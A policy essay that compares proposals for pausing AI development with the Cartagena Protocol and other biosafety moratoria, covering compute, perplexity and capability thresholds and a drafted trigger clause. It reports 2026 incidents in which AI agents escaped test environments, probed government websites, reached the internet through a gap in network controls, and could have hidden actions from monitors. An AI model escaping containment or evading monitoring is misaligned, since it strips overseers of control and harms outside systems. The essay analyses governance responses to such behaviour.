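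Incidents have stopped trade in modified crops several times. In 2013 American officials announced that a farmer in Oregon had found Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat growing in a field, nine years after the company shelved it. Japan suspended purchases of the affected class of wheat for about two months. The great advantage of waiting for an incident is that nobody can then call the danger hypothetical, but the wheat had already escaped by the time Japan acted. That delay was tolerable with one field of wheat, but it might not be with an AI system that can copy itself.

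In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues for "building the brakes", meaning that societies should gain the ability to restrain AI before they have strong evidence that restraint is necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The evidence might still come from an incident, but governments would not first have to argue over who has the power to act.

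A political decision can start a pause without a laboratory finding, as it did when Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in a 2005 referendum. Nobody could game that result by redesigning a test, but political decisions can be arbitrary. A government can start or end a pause because an election is near. The 2023 open letter on AI was also somewhat arbitrary. Its signatories called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, although no test had shown that danger began just above that level.

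### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI halted parts of its work twice in 2026. The Hugging Face incident in July was one cause of the summer pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three times in three weeks that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, each time with safeguards deliberately lowered.

The other cause was a test result. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to Constantin, OpenAI's earlier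 models had gone no higher than the level below. The company stopped work on Astra that lacked the controls its framework required, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of every run in which the model acted as an agent.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It names both causes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, where it still describes the evidence on Astra as preliminary. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that for two weeks the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. The start date depends on what one counts, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*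 (2026) puts it in July.

OpenAI used the time to build up its monitoring. Deutscher writes that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model. Staff then had another 30 minutes to halt the activity unless they could rule out malice. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, a substantial amount for a company to commit voluntarily.

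The terms for resuming were vague. In the announcement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to "take the time necessary to meet those standards" for monitoring, alignment and security. The company had set the standards itself and judged whether it had met them. Government agencies and safety groups were to help test Astra, but the announcement gave them no say over when training could restart. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

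By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had therefore slowed down while it was unsure, much as Article 10.6 would have allowed a government to do. Once it was sure, it called for stronger safeguards but did not end work on Astra.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's September pause began with a failure during training. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work without the live internet reached it through a gap it found in the network controls, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also gave up training the model involved, even though the training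 process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI bases its explanation for the pause on its safety case, a written argument for why an activity is safe enough to continue. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The training incident exposed a gap in the network controls, so the argument no longer held. AsiaOne connects the pause with OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. That disclosure may have added to the pressure, but in its report OpenAI gives the training incident as the reason.

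This time OpenAI said that before resuming it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were better than August's, because an outsider with access could check whether the company had met them. But OpenAI set no pass mark for the red-teaming. The condition in its public statement, as AsiaOne quotes it, was looser still. Work would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to pause again as AI developed.

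Work resumed on 1 October, within a week of the public announcement, and the public learned that it had resumed on 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming. This counts in favour of the exercise, but another week of it might have found more flaws. OpenAI also barred internet access while training its frontier models as a precaution, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

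OpenAI again judged for itself whether its conditions had been met. The day before it disclosed the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published results from a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

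Still, a company can stop a training run on the day something goes wrong, which few governments could do. OpenAI also stopped more than the run that had failed. But no one outside the company had the power to keep the pause going.

### Company thresholds as triggers

OpenAI's Critical level is an example of a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a restriction or safeguard begins to apply. Leading developers have written such thresholds into their policies. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing proposal, competitors would also pause when one company's model fails such a test.

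Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic both set the thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them.

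Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The doubt is serious because a test can only measure a model that already exists. If ability rises gradually, reaching the lower threshold gives a developer time to prepare for the higher one. If it jumps, a developer might find a model below the higher threshold in one round of tests and well past it in the next, when the dangerous model is already on the company's servers.

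A developer can guard against this by setting the line well below the level it fears, or by treating an unclear test result as crossing the line. OpenAI did the second in August, when it acted because it could not rule the capability out. This approach brings back some of the Protocol's uncertainty, but ties it to one named capability and a set of tests, so it avoids much of the problem of a trigger that any new technology would meet.

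### A trigger clause for cyberattack capability

A law could combine the Protocol's permission to act under uncertainty with the SPS duties to investigate and review. For the capability that worried OpenAI in August, it might read as follows:

1. This clause covers any model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.
2. If a test, an incident or a developer's records give the authority specific reason to suspect that a model has this ability, or will gain it during the current training run, the authority may order the developer to stop training the model and running it with tools. Uncertainty about the extent of the ability does not prevent such an order.
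3. The authority must publish its reasons and the evidence behind them, except for details that would help an attacker.
4. Within 14 days the authority must begin the tests needed to settle the doubt. The developer must give access to the model and pay for the tests.
5. The authority must review the order at least every 60 days and lift it, narrow it or renew it with fresh reasons. If the authority misses a review, the order lapses, unless the developer has withheld access.

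Paragraph 2 follows Article 10.6, with "specific reason" added so that general ignorance about AI is not enough to start a pause. The later paragraphs follow Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, except that the duty to seek information no longer falls on the government alone. Leaving it there would work badly, because a developer holds the model and could wait for the order to expire. The 14-day and 60-day periods are illustrative.

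The tests and reviews would be the hardest part for countries to negotiate. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. International evaluators might need to see algorithms and other secrets before they could approve anything. Negotiators may be tempted to agree on the halt and leave the tests and reviews for later. The Montreal negotiators did something similar when they kept the permission to refuse and deleted the review. Carlsmith warns that if a global halt cannot hold for long, questions about approving further work may soon become urgent.

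Given the facts of August 2026, an authority could have used this clause as soon as OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This uncertainty had been resolved by 1 September, so ordinary rules on the safeguards for such a model would then have had to replace the clause, just as a full risk assessment replaces Article 5.7 when the evidence is sufficient.

The September incident is a harder case, because slipping past one network restriction does not show that an agent can break into many well-protected systems. A court might well find that the authority had no specific reason to act. Yet it was the clearer failure of the two, because a control that OpenAI relied on had stopped working. The clause would need a second ground for an order, the failure of any control on which the developer's safety case depends.

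A trigger that depends on evidence also gives developers a reason not to look for any. A company that never tests a model for this ability has no worrying result to report. The law would therefore have to require tests at set points in training and treat a missing test as a reason for suspicion. Under the Protocol's consent procedure, a seed exporter that supplies no information similarly cannot ship.

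## What a pause covers and what it exempts

A government that orders a halt has to define what must stop. Developers can carry on the dangerous work in a slightly different form if the definition is too narrow, but one that is too wide stops harmless work, and the people who wanted that work will turn against the halt. The Cartagena negotiators defined the living modified organism (LMO) and then exempted several large groups of LMOs from the consent procedure. Plant breeders have since found new techniques that fit the definition poorly, and AI developers change their methods much faster than plant breeders.

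### The two-part definition

Article 3 of the Cartagena Protocol defines a living modified organism (LMO) as one with "a novel combination of genetic material" obtained "through the use of modern biotechnology" (reproduced in Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). The definition depends on how the organism was made as well as on the result. A tomato from an ordinary cross may have a new combination of genes, but it is not an LMO because crossing is not modern biotechnology.

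Modern biotechnology means either "in vitro nucleic acid techniques", which involve working on DNA or RNA outside a living organism, or fusing cells from different taxonomic families. To count, a technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction and not be used in traditional breeding. A living organism is anything that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile organisms, so a seed engineered to produce sterile plants is still covered.

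Article 4 applies the Protocol to all LMOs that may harm biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". The last phrase has two possible meanings, according to the explanatory guide to the Protocol by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Several delegations thought other bodies should deal with direct effects on health. On their reading, a health risk counts only if it results from harm to biodiversity. Many developing countries wanted health to have equal weight, so more allergenic pollen would count even if it harmed no wild plant. The European Union introduced the wording early, and negotiators kept it without settling what it meant, so each Party can choose its own reading.

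### What skips the consent procedure

The exemptions were mostly gains for the exporters in the Miami Group, though each also had a practical argument behind it.

Under the exemption for human medicines, an engineered live vaccine does not need a second permit after medicine regulators have assessed it. In an epidemic, a second permit could delay the vaccine. Animal vaccines remain covered. A state may still require a risk assessment before it admits any living modified organism (LMO), including a medicine.

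Without the transit exemption, a coastal state could block seed that a landlocked neighbour had agreed to import. The transit state may still regulate how the cargo travels through its territory.

Contained use is work inside a facility under measures that "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the outside environment and their impact on it. LMOs imported for such work are exempt from the consent procedure if the work meets the importing state's standards. Laboratories depend on this exemption because they often exchange modified bacteria and mice, and an importing state may take 270 days to decide on an application. IUCN reports that 581,740 procedures in Great Britain in 2000 used or bred genetically modified animals, about 99 per cent of them involving mice.

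Commodity LMOs, such as grain for food or feed, were the exemption worth the most money. The United States, Argentina and Canada, all members of the Miami Group, grew about 51 million hectares of modified crops in 2001, according to IUCN. Farmers can plant grain sold as feed, so whether a kernel counts as a commodity or a seed depends on what the importer intends to do with it. An AI law that exempted models by their intended use would have the same problem, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

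Under Article 7, the Parties can also narrow the consent procedure over time by exempting LMOs that they have jointly identified as unlikely to cause harm.

### How gene editing outgrew the definition

The negotiators of the 1990s mostly had transgenic crops in mind, which carry a gene from another species. Gene editing, which spread quickly after 2012, lets a breeder cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place. The plant's cells repair the cut, often losing a few letters of the sequence, and the finished plant may contain no foreign DNA.

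The Protocol's text does not settle whether such a plant is an LMO. The breeder used an in vitro technique, and the exact sequence may be new, which both support calling it one. But the same deletion could occur by chance in a field, so it is hard to say that the technique overcomes a natural barrier. Brazil, a Party to the Protocol, has decided case by case since 2018 whether an edited product falls under its GMO law.

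In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants meet the EU's own definition of a GMO. EU law exempts plants that breeders produce by deliberately causing mutations (mutagenesis), but the court limited this exemption to methods with a long safety record. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations since the mid-twentieth century, so those methods qualified and gene editing did not.

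Legislators had exempted the older methods because of long experience with them, so the ruling was a reasonable reading of the law. But it is an odd guide to risk, because a plant with many random mutations from radiation can go straight to market, while one with a single known deletion needs full authorisation.

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a regulation on new genomic techniques, which both institutions still had to adopt formally. It would divide edited plants into two categories. Plants that could also have come from nature or conventional breeding would be exempt from most GMO rules once officials had confirmed their status. All other edited plants would stay under the GMO rules, and so would any plant edited to tolerate herbicides, however small the edit.

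| Wheat plant | Cartagena Protocol | EU law after the 2018 ruling | EU text agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated with radiation | Not an LMO | Exempt from the GMO rules | Exempt, as before |
| One small deletion, made by gene editing | Disputed | Needs full authorisation | Free of most GMO rules after a status check |
| Carries a gene from a bacterium | LMO | Needs full authorisation | Needs full authorisation |

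The new rules would apply two years after the regulation enters into force, which would be more than nine years after the ruling. Plant breeding could tolerate that delay, but a definition of frontier AI based on today's training methods would probably need revision within a year or two.

### The Convention's own moratoria

The parent Convention's decisions on terminator seeds, geoengineering and gene drives are much shorter than a treaty and define each technology by what it does.

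Decision V/5, on terminator seeds, recommends no field tests "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing", and no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have examined the ecological and social effects, including those on food security. A company may still work on such seeds in a greenhouse. The wording does not depend on a particular technique, so it would very likely still cover a breeder who used gene editing to make a sterile seed.

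Decision X/33, from 2010, asks governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" without an adequate scientific basis. Its definition of geo-engineering covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or draw carbon from the atmosphere on a large scale, but excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. The decision exempts small, controlled studies without specifying how small they must be or whether an outdoor experiment can count as controlled. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. The amount was tiny, but the release was not part of a carefully assessed study. Mexico's government announced a ban the following January, citing the Convention's moratorium.

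Decision 14/19, from 2018, calls on governments to "only consider introducing" organisms with gene drives into the environment after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected. These conditions apply to experimental releases too. An exception for small field trials would make little sense, because a few escaped insects could spread the gene drive.

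None of the three decisions is legally binding. The members wrote "recommends", "invites" and "calls upon", and no one can penalise a government that ignores the decisions. They have influence when a state adopts them as its own law, as Mexico said it would. India and Brazil have banned terminator seeds by statute.

In October 2025, members of IUCN, who include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a call for a much broader limit, a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They adopted a policy of judging synthetic biology case by case. The moratorium would have covered gene-drive mosquitoes and also corals engineered to survive warmer water, which some conservationists hope for. The proposal may well have failed because it was so broad.

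### Limiting AI by training compute

The most detailed proposal for an AI halt sets its main limit by computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, that a developer uses to train a model:

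- Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP is free.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. They set the compute threshold for prohibited training low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold, so a developer could not train another model like it.

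The draft also prohibits concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do real experiments on its own hardware without coming near the prohibited scale.

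The great advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the rule applies. But compute measures effort, so the rule also covers large runs that produce harmless specialised systems and misses dangerous models that took little effort to train.

The second problem is serious. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that recent gains owe much to better algorithms. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident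 outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, although it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" models may not include the largest ones. The disclosure does less damage to the draft agreement than to SB 53, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is still fifty times above the prohibited level.

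The draft's margin would shrink, however, as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with less than 10^24 in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the threshold will become more capable over time, and they would let the parties change the threshold.

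### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Their draft prohibits work that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. The Convention's decisions, by contrast, do not restrict laboratory research, and the geoengineering decision even exempts some small studies outside the laboratory. A better method of making terminator seeds does no harm until somebody plants the seeds, but a better training algorithm could let anyone with a modest number of chips train a prohibited model.

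A research limit will also restrict useful work. A method that makes training cheaper would help a hospital build a diagnostic tool and a developer build a stronger general model. Alignment research often requires finding out how models work, and the findings can suggest ways to improve them, so a strict limit would stop some of that research too.

It would also miss a lot of research, because an algorithm can fit on a page and a researcher can think of one at home. Officials would need to read research proposals and judge where the work might lead, which is much harder than counting chips. AI systems also do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a rule written for human researchers might miss a large part of it.

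### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would account for better algorithms as well as more chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI's abilities come mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*) and promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

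Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An evaluator gives the model real text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

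Developers usually report the natural logarithm of this figure, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is about 1.04 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the stronger one. Stronger models have lower scores, so an agreed lower limit of 0.8 would allow the weaker model and stop the stronger one.

OpenAI's published scores are log-perplexities. Stanciuc reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and began solving long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that nobody yet knows how to test for. Such abilities are the best argument for a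 perplexity limit, because it could stop a model before anyone knew which danger to look for.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The main limitation is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The last two columns apply two hypothetical limits to them.

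| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | With a loss limit of 0.88 | With a capability limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 and lets through the two more capable models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have let through most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

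Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Mowshowitz points out that even honest developers would struggle to compare scores because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity on that word is 2.77. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its average is 1.39, half the first model's score. Averaging by character would fix this, though developers would still need to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

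The last objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

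Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity and conceded that some techniques make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. The two scientists therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both want several measures and neither has specified a limit. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

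Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using data on open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, since developers under a limit would put all their effort into the methods still allowed. Halving the speed would not be a pause, though it might satisfy people who want to pace AI development.

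### Limiting capability directly

Kaplan would rather measure the finished model. According to Faisal, the plan is to track a general capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

Capability tests come closest to the harm people want to prevent, much as the decision on terminator seeds covers any method of making them. They would still stop some useful models. A security company's model that finds flaws so that engineers can fix them would fail a test of hacking ability. The tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for or that a model does not show. According to 杨, Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make good results less reassuring.

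Tests also require an existing model, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts, so drafters will probably want both. They could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must report and run tests, and the test results to decide what has to stop.

What a pause covers depends heavily on how drafters combine a compute threshold and a capability test. An organism has to meet both parts of the Protocol's definition, which is why an edited plant with an arguably ordinary genome can fall outside it. An AI law written the same way would cover only models that were both large and dangerous, leaving out small dangerous ones. A better rule would stop any model that fails a capability test, however little compute it took. It would also require tests below the compute threshold where a developer's earlier models had come close to failing. This rule would put more work on efficient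 developers such as Anthropic, which says it accepts that consequence for the compute threshold.

### Should a pause exempt contained work?

A pause on release alone would leave training and internal testing unrestricted, much as the Protocol exempts contained use from its consent procedure. Developers would accept this kind of pause most readily, but it is the hardest kind to defend after the events of 2026.

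The Protocol exempts contained use only if containment measures "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the environment, and the importing state sets the standards. The negotiators left laboratory work to national law rather than declaring it safe. European rules, for instance, sort work with modified micro-organisms into four classes, with stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. Even good containment sometimes fails. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby.

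The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in testing, and the one that got onto the live internet in September was in training, so a pause that exempted internal work would not have stopped the testing or the training. Unlike a virus, which can escape only if there happens to be a gap in containment, a capable AI agent can search for a gap, and training may reward it for finding one. Developers also deliberately lower some safeguards during tests to see what a model can do. That makes testing one of the riskier stages, whereas biosafety rules assume that the risk rises when an organism leaves the building.

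A contained model can also add to the danger without escaping, by helping its developer build a stronger one. To address this, Amodei's proposal, as Faisal describes it, would have companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A biosafety official would find this wait strange, since it restricts use inside the laboratory before anyone has proposed a release. In late November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concern about self-improvement.

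Researchers need to study capable models to make them safer, so removing the exemption would be a mistake. The exemption could instead let a developer keep training or testing a covered model if the model had no connection to outside networks, an independent team had tried and failed to break out of its containment, and the developer used the results only for safety research. It would end automatically after an escape. Isolation from the internet would probably have prevented both of OpenAI's escapes. The safety-research condition would be much harder to enforce, since what a company learns from studying one model may help it train the next.

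## Approval case by case before import

When an exemption has conditions, someone must judge in each case whether the applicant has met them. The Cartagena Protocol has given importing states one such procedure since 2003, called advance informed agreement, which covers seed and other organisms meant for release. A country can use it to refuse one variety of maize and admit another without declaring a moratorium.

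### From notification to decision

The exporting state must notify the importing state's competent national authority (the office named for this work) in writing, or require the exporter to do so. Under Annex I, the notice must identify the exporter and the importer, describe the organism and its modification, give the intended use and quantity, include an existing risk assessment, and state whether the organism is legal in the exporting country. The exporter can ask the authority to keep commercial secrets confidential. In the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, that protection does not cover the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

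Within 90 days of receiving the notice, the authority must acknowledge it, say whether the file looks complete, and say whether it will follow the Protocol's procedure or its own national one, which must be consistent with the Protocol. By the same deadline, it must tell the exporter whether the shipment has to wait for written consent or can go ahead once at least 90 days have passed without it. A state can therefore choose to treat silence as approval for a particular import.

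If the authority requires written consent, it must answer within 270 days of receiving the notice and post the answer in the Biosafety Clearing-House. It has four options:

1. Approve the import, with or without conditions, and say how the approval applies to later shipments of the same organism.
2. Refuse it.
3. Ask for more information, which stops the clock until the exporter supplies it.
4. Extend the deadline by a stated period.

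The authority must give reasons for every answer except an unconditional approval. It must base the decision on a risk assessment, though the precaution clause allows a refusal when the evidence is uncertain. The third and fourth options only postpone the decision. The Protocol does not limit the length or number of extensions, so an authority could probably delay for years without breaking a rule.

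The authority can also fail to respond. Missing either deadline breaches its duty to answer, but the Protocol provides that neither failure implies consent, so the exporter still cannot ship the seed. In one respect the exporter is then worse off than after a refusal, because the duty to give reasons and the right to request a review both depend on a decision.

### The lighter path for grain

Article 11 covers commodity LMOs, such as grain for food or feed. A state that approves a modified crop for its own market must post the decision in the Clearing-House within fifteen days, so that other Parties know the crop may be exported. Those Parties can control its import under their own law. A developing country that has no such law can declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide before the first import, based on a risk assessment and within 270 days.

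Here too, the negotiators argued about whether silence should count as consent. IISD records that the Like-Minded Group feared the chairman's draft would allow implicit consent to grain imports, and that the Compromise Group held that a failure to respond should not imply consent. The point was still unresolved the day before the final session. Under the adopted text, if a country has made this declaration and then misses its deadline, it has neither consented nor refused, unless it has specified otherwise.

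An understaffed government therefore gets opposite results for seed and grain. Seed stays out if the government ignores the application, but nothing in the Protocol delays a grain shipment if the government has no law on grain and has made no declaration. Farmers may then plant some of that grain.

Nearly all the trade by weight falls under the commodity procedure, as Cosbey and Burgiel expected in 2000. Brazil exports roughly 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, most of them genetically modified and intended for crushing or feed, while seed shipments are far smaller.

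### Reviewing a decision, and reviewing the treaty

Under Article 12, an importing state may change a decision at any time in light of new scientific information about possible harm. It can withdraw an approval or lift a refusal this way. It then has 30 days to inform the Clearing-House and anyone who has previously notified it of shipments of that organism, and must explain the change.

An exporter can request a review by citing new information or changed circumstances that could affect the risk assessment. The importing state must reply within 90 days and give reasons. But the authority that made the decision also reviews it, and the article provides no appeal to anyone else. The Protocol also sets no expiry date for refusals, so one that nobody challenges can last indefinitely.

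Article 35 requires the Parties to evaluate the whole Protocol, including its procedures, at least every five years. They completed the fourth evaluation in 2022 and prepared the fifth for their meeting in October 2026. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists the indicators for the fifth, which include the shares of Parties that have biosafety measures, that have qualified staff and that submitted national reports on time. None measures how long importing states take to decide or how often they fail to answer, so the evaluation would be a poor way to discover that the 270-day limit was not working.

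### How states have used the procedure

Few states have used the full procedure recently. *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), by the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), draws on national reports that 99 Parties had submitted by January 2020. Nineteen Parties said they had received a notification of an import for release during the reporting period, and fifteen had taken a decision on one. Seven of the fifteen reported an approval with conditions, two an approval without conditions, and two a refusal. The paper gives no outcome for the other four.

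Both figures are lower than in the earlier reports used for comparison, and the fall was steepest among western countries. Some of the fall may be due to a change in the questionnaire, which first covered notifications at any time and later covered only the reporting period.

The number of decisions on LMOs in the Clearing-House rose from 650 in January 2012 to 2,134 in January 2020, and 96 per cent of the later total had a matching risk assessment. These totals combine decisions on release with decisions on commodities. Since so few Parties had decided on an import for release, most of the new entries probably concern food and feed. Risk assessments were also unevenly spread among Parties. Of those that carried out any in the reporting period, a quarter did 100 or more and 29 per cent did fewer than ten.

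Many authorities are short of staff and money. According to CBD, 94 per cent of Parties had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47 per cent considered the number adequate. Just over a third had predictable and reliable funding. In the western group, 83 per cent of Parties said they had no unmet needs for training and other capacity-building, but no Party in Africa or in Latin America and the Caribbean said so.

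Some states still lack basic biosafety measures. CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists thirteen Parties, including Algeria and Saudi Arabia, that had not supplied details of a competent national authority, so exporters to those countries may not know where to send a notice. The committee was also following eighteen plans from Parties that still had to put biosafety measures in place, and six more Parties had not answered repeated requests to prepare a plan.

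There were few decisions mainly because there were few notifications, as most of the states that received a notification also took a decision. These shortages may matter earlier, by discouraging applications, since a seed company has little reason to apply in a country with no biosafety law and no office to read the file.

Even so, missing paperwork does not reliably keep modified crops out. The committee lists Paraguay among seven Parties that reported having some national measures but had published either none of them in the Clearing-House or only a framework from an aid project. Yet Paraguayan farmers grow modified soybeans on millions of hectares.

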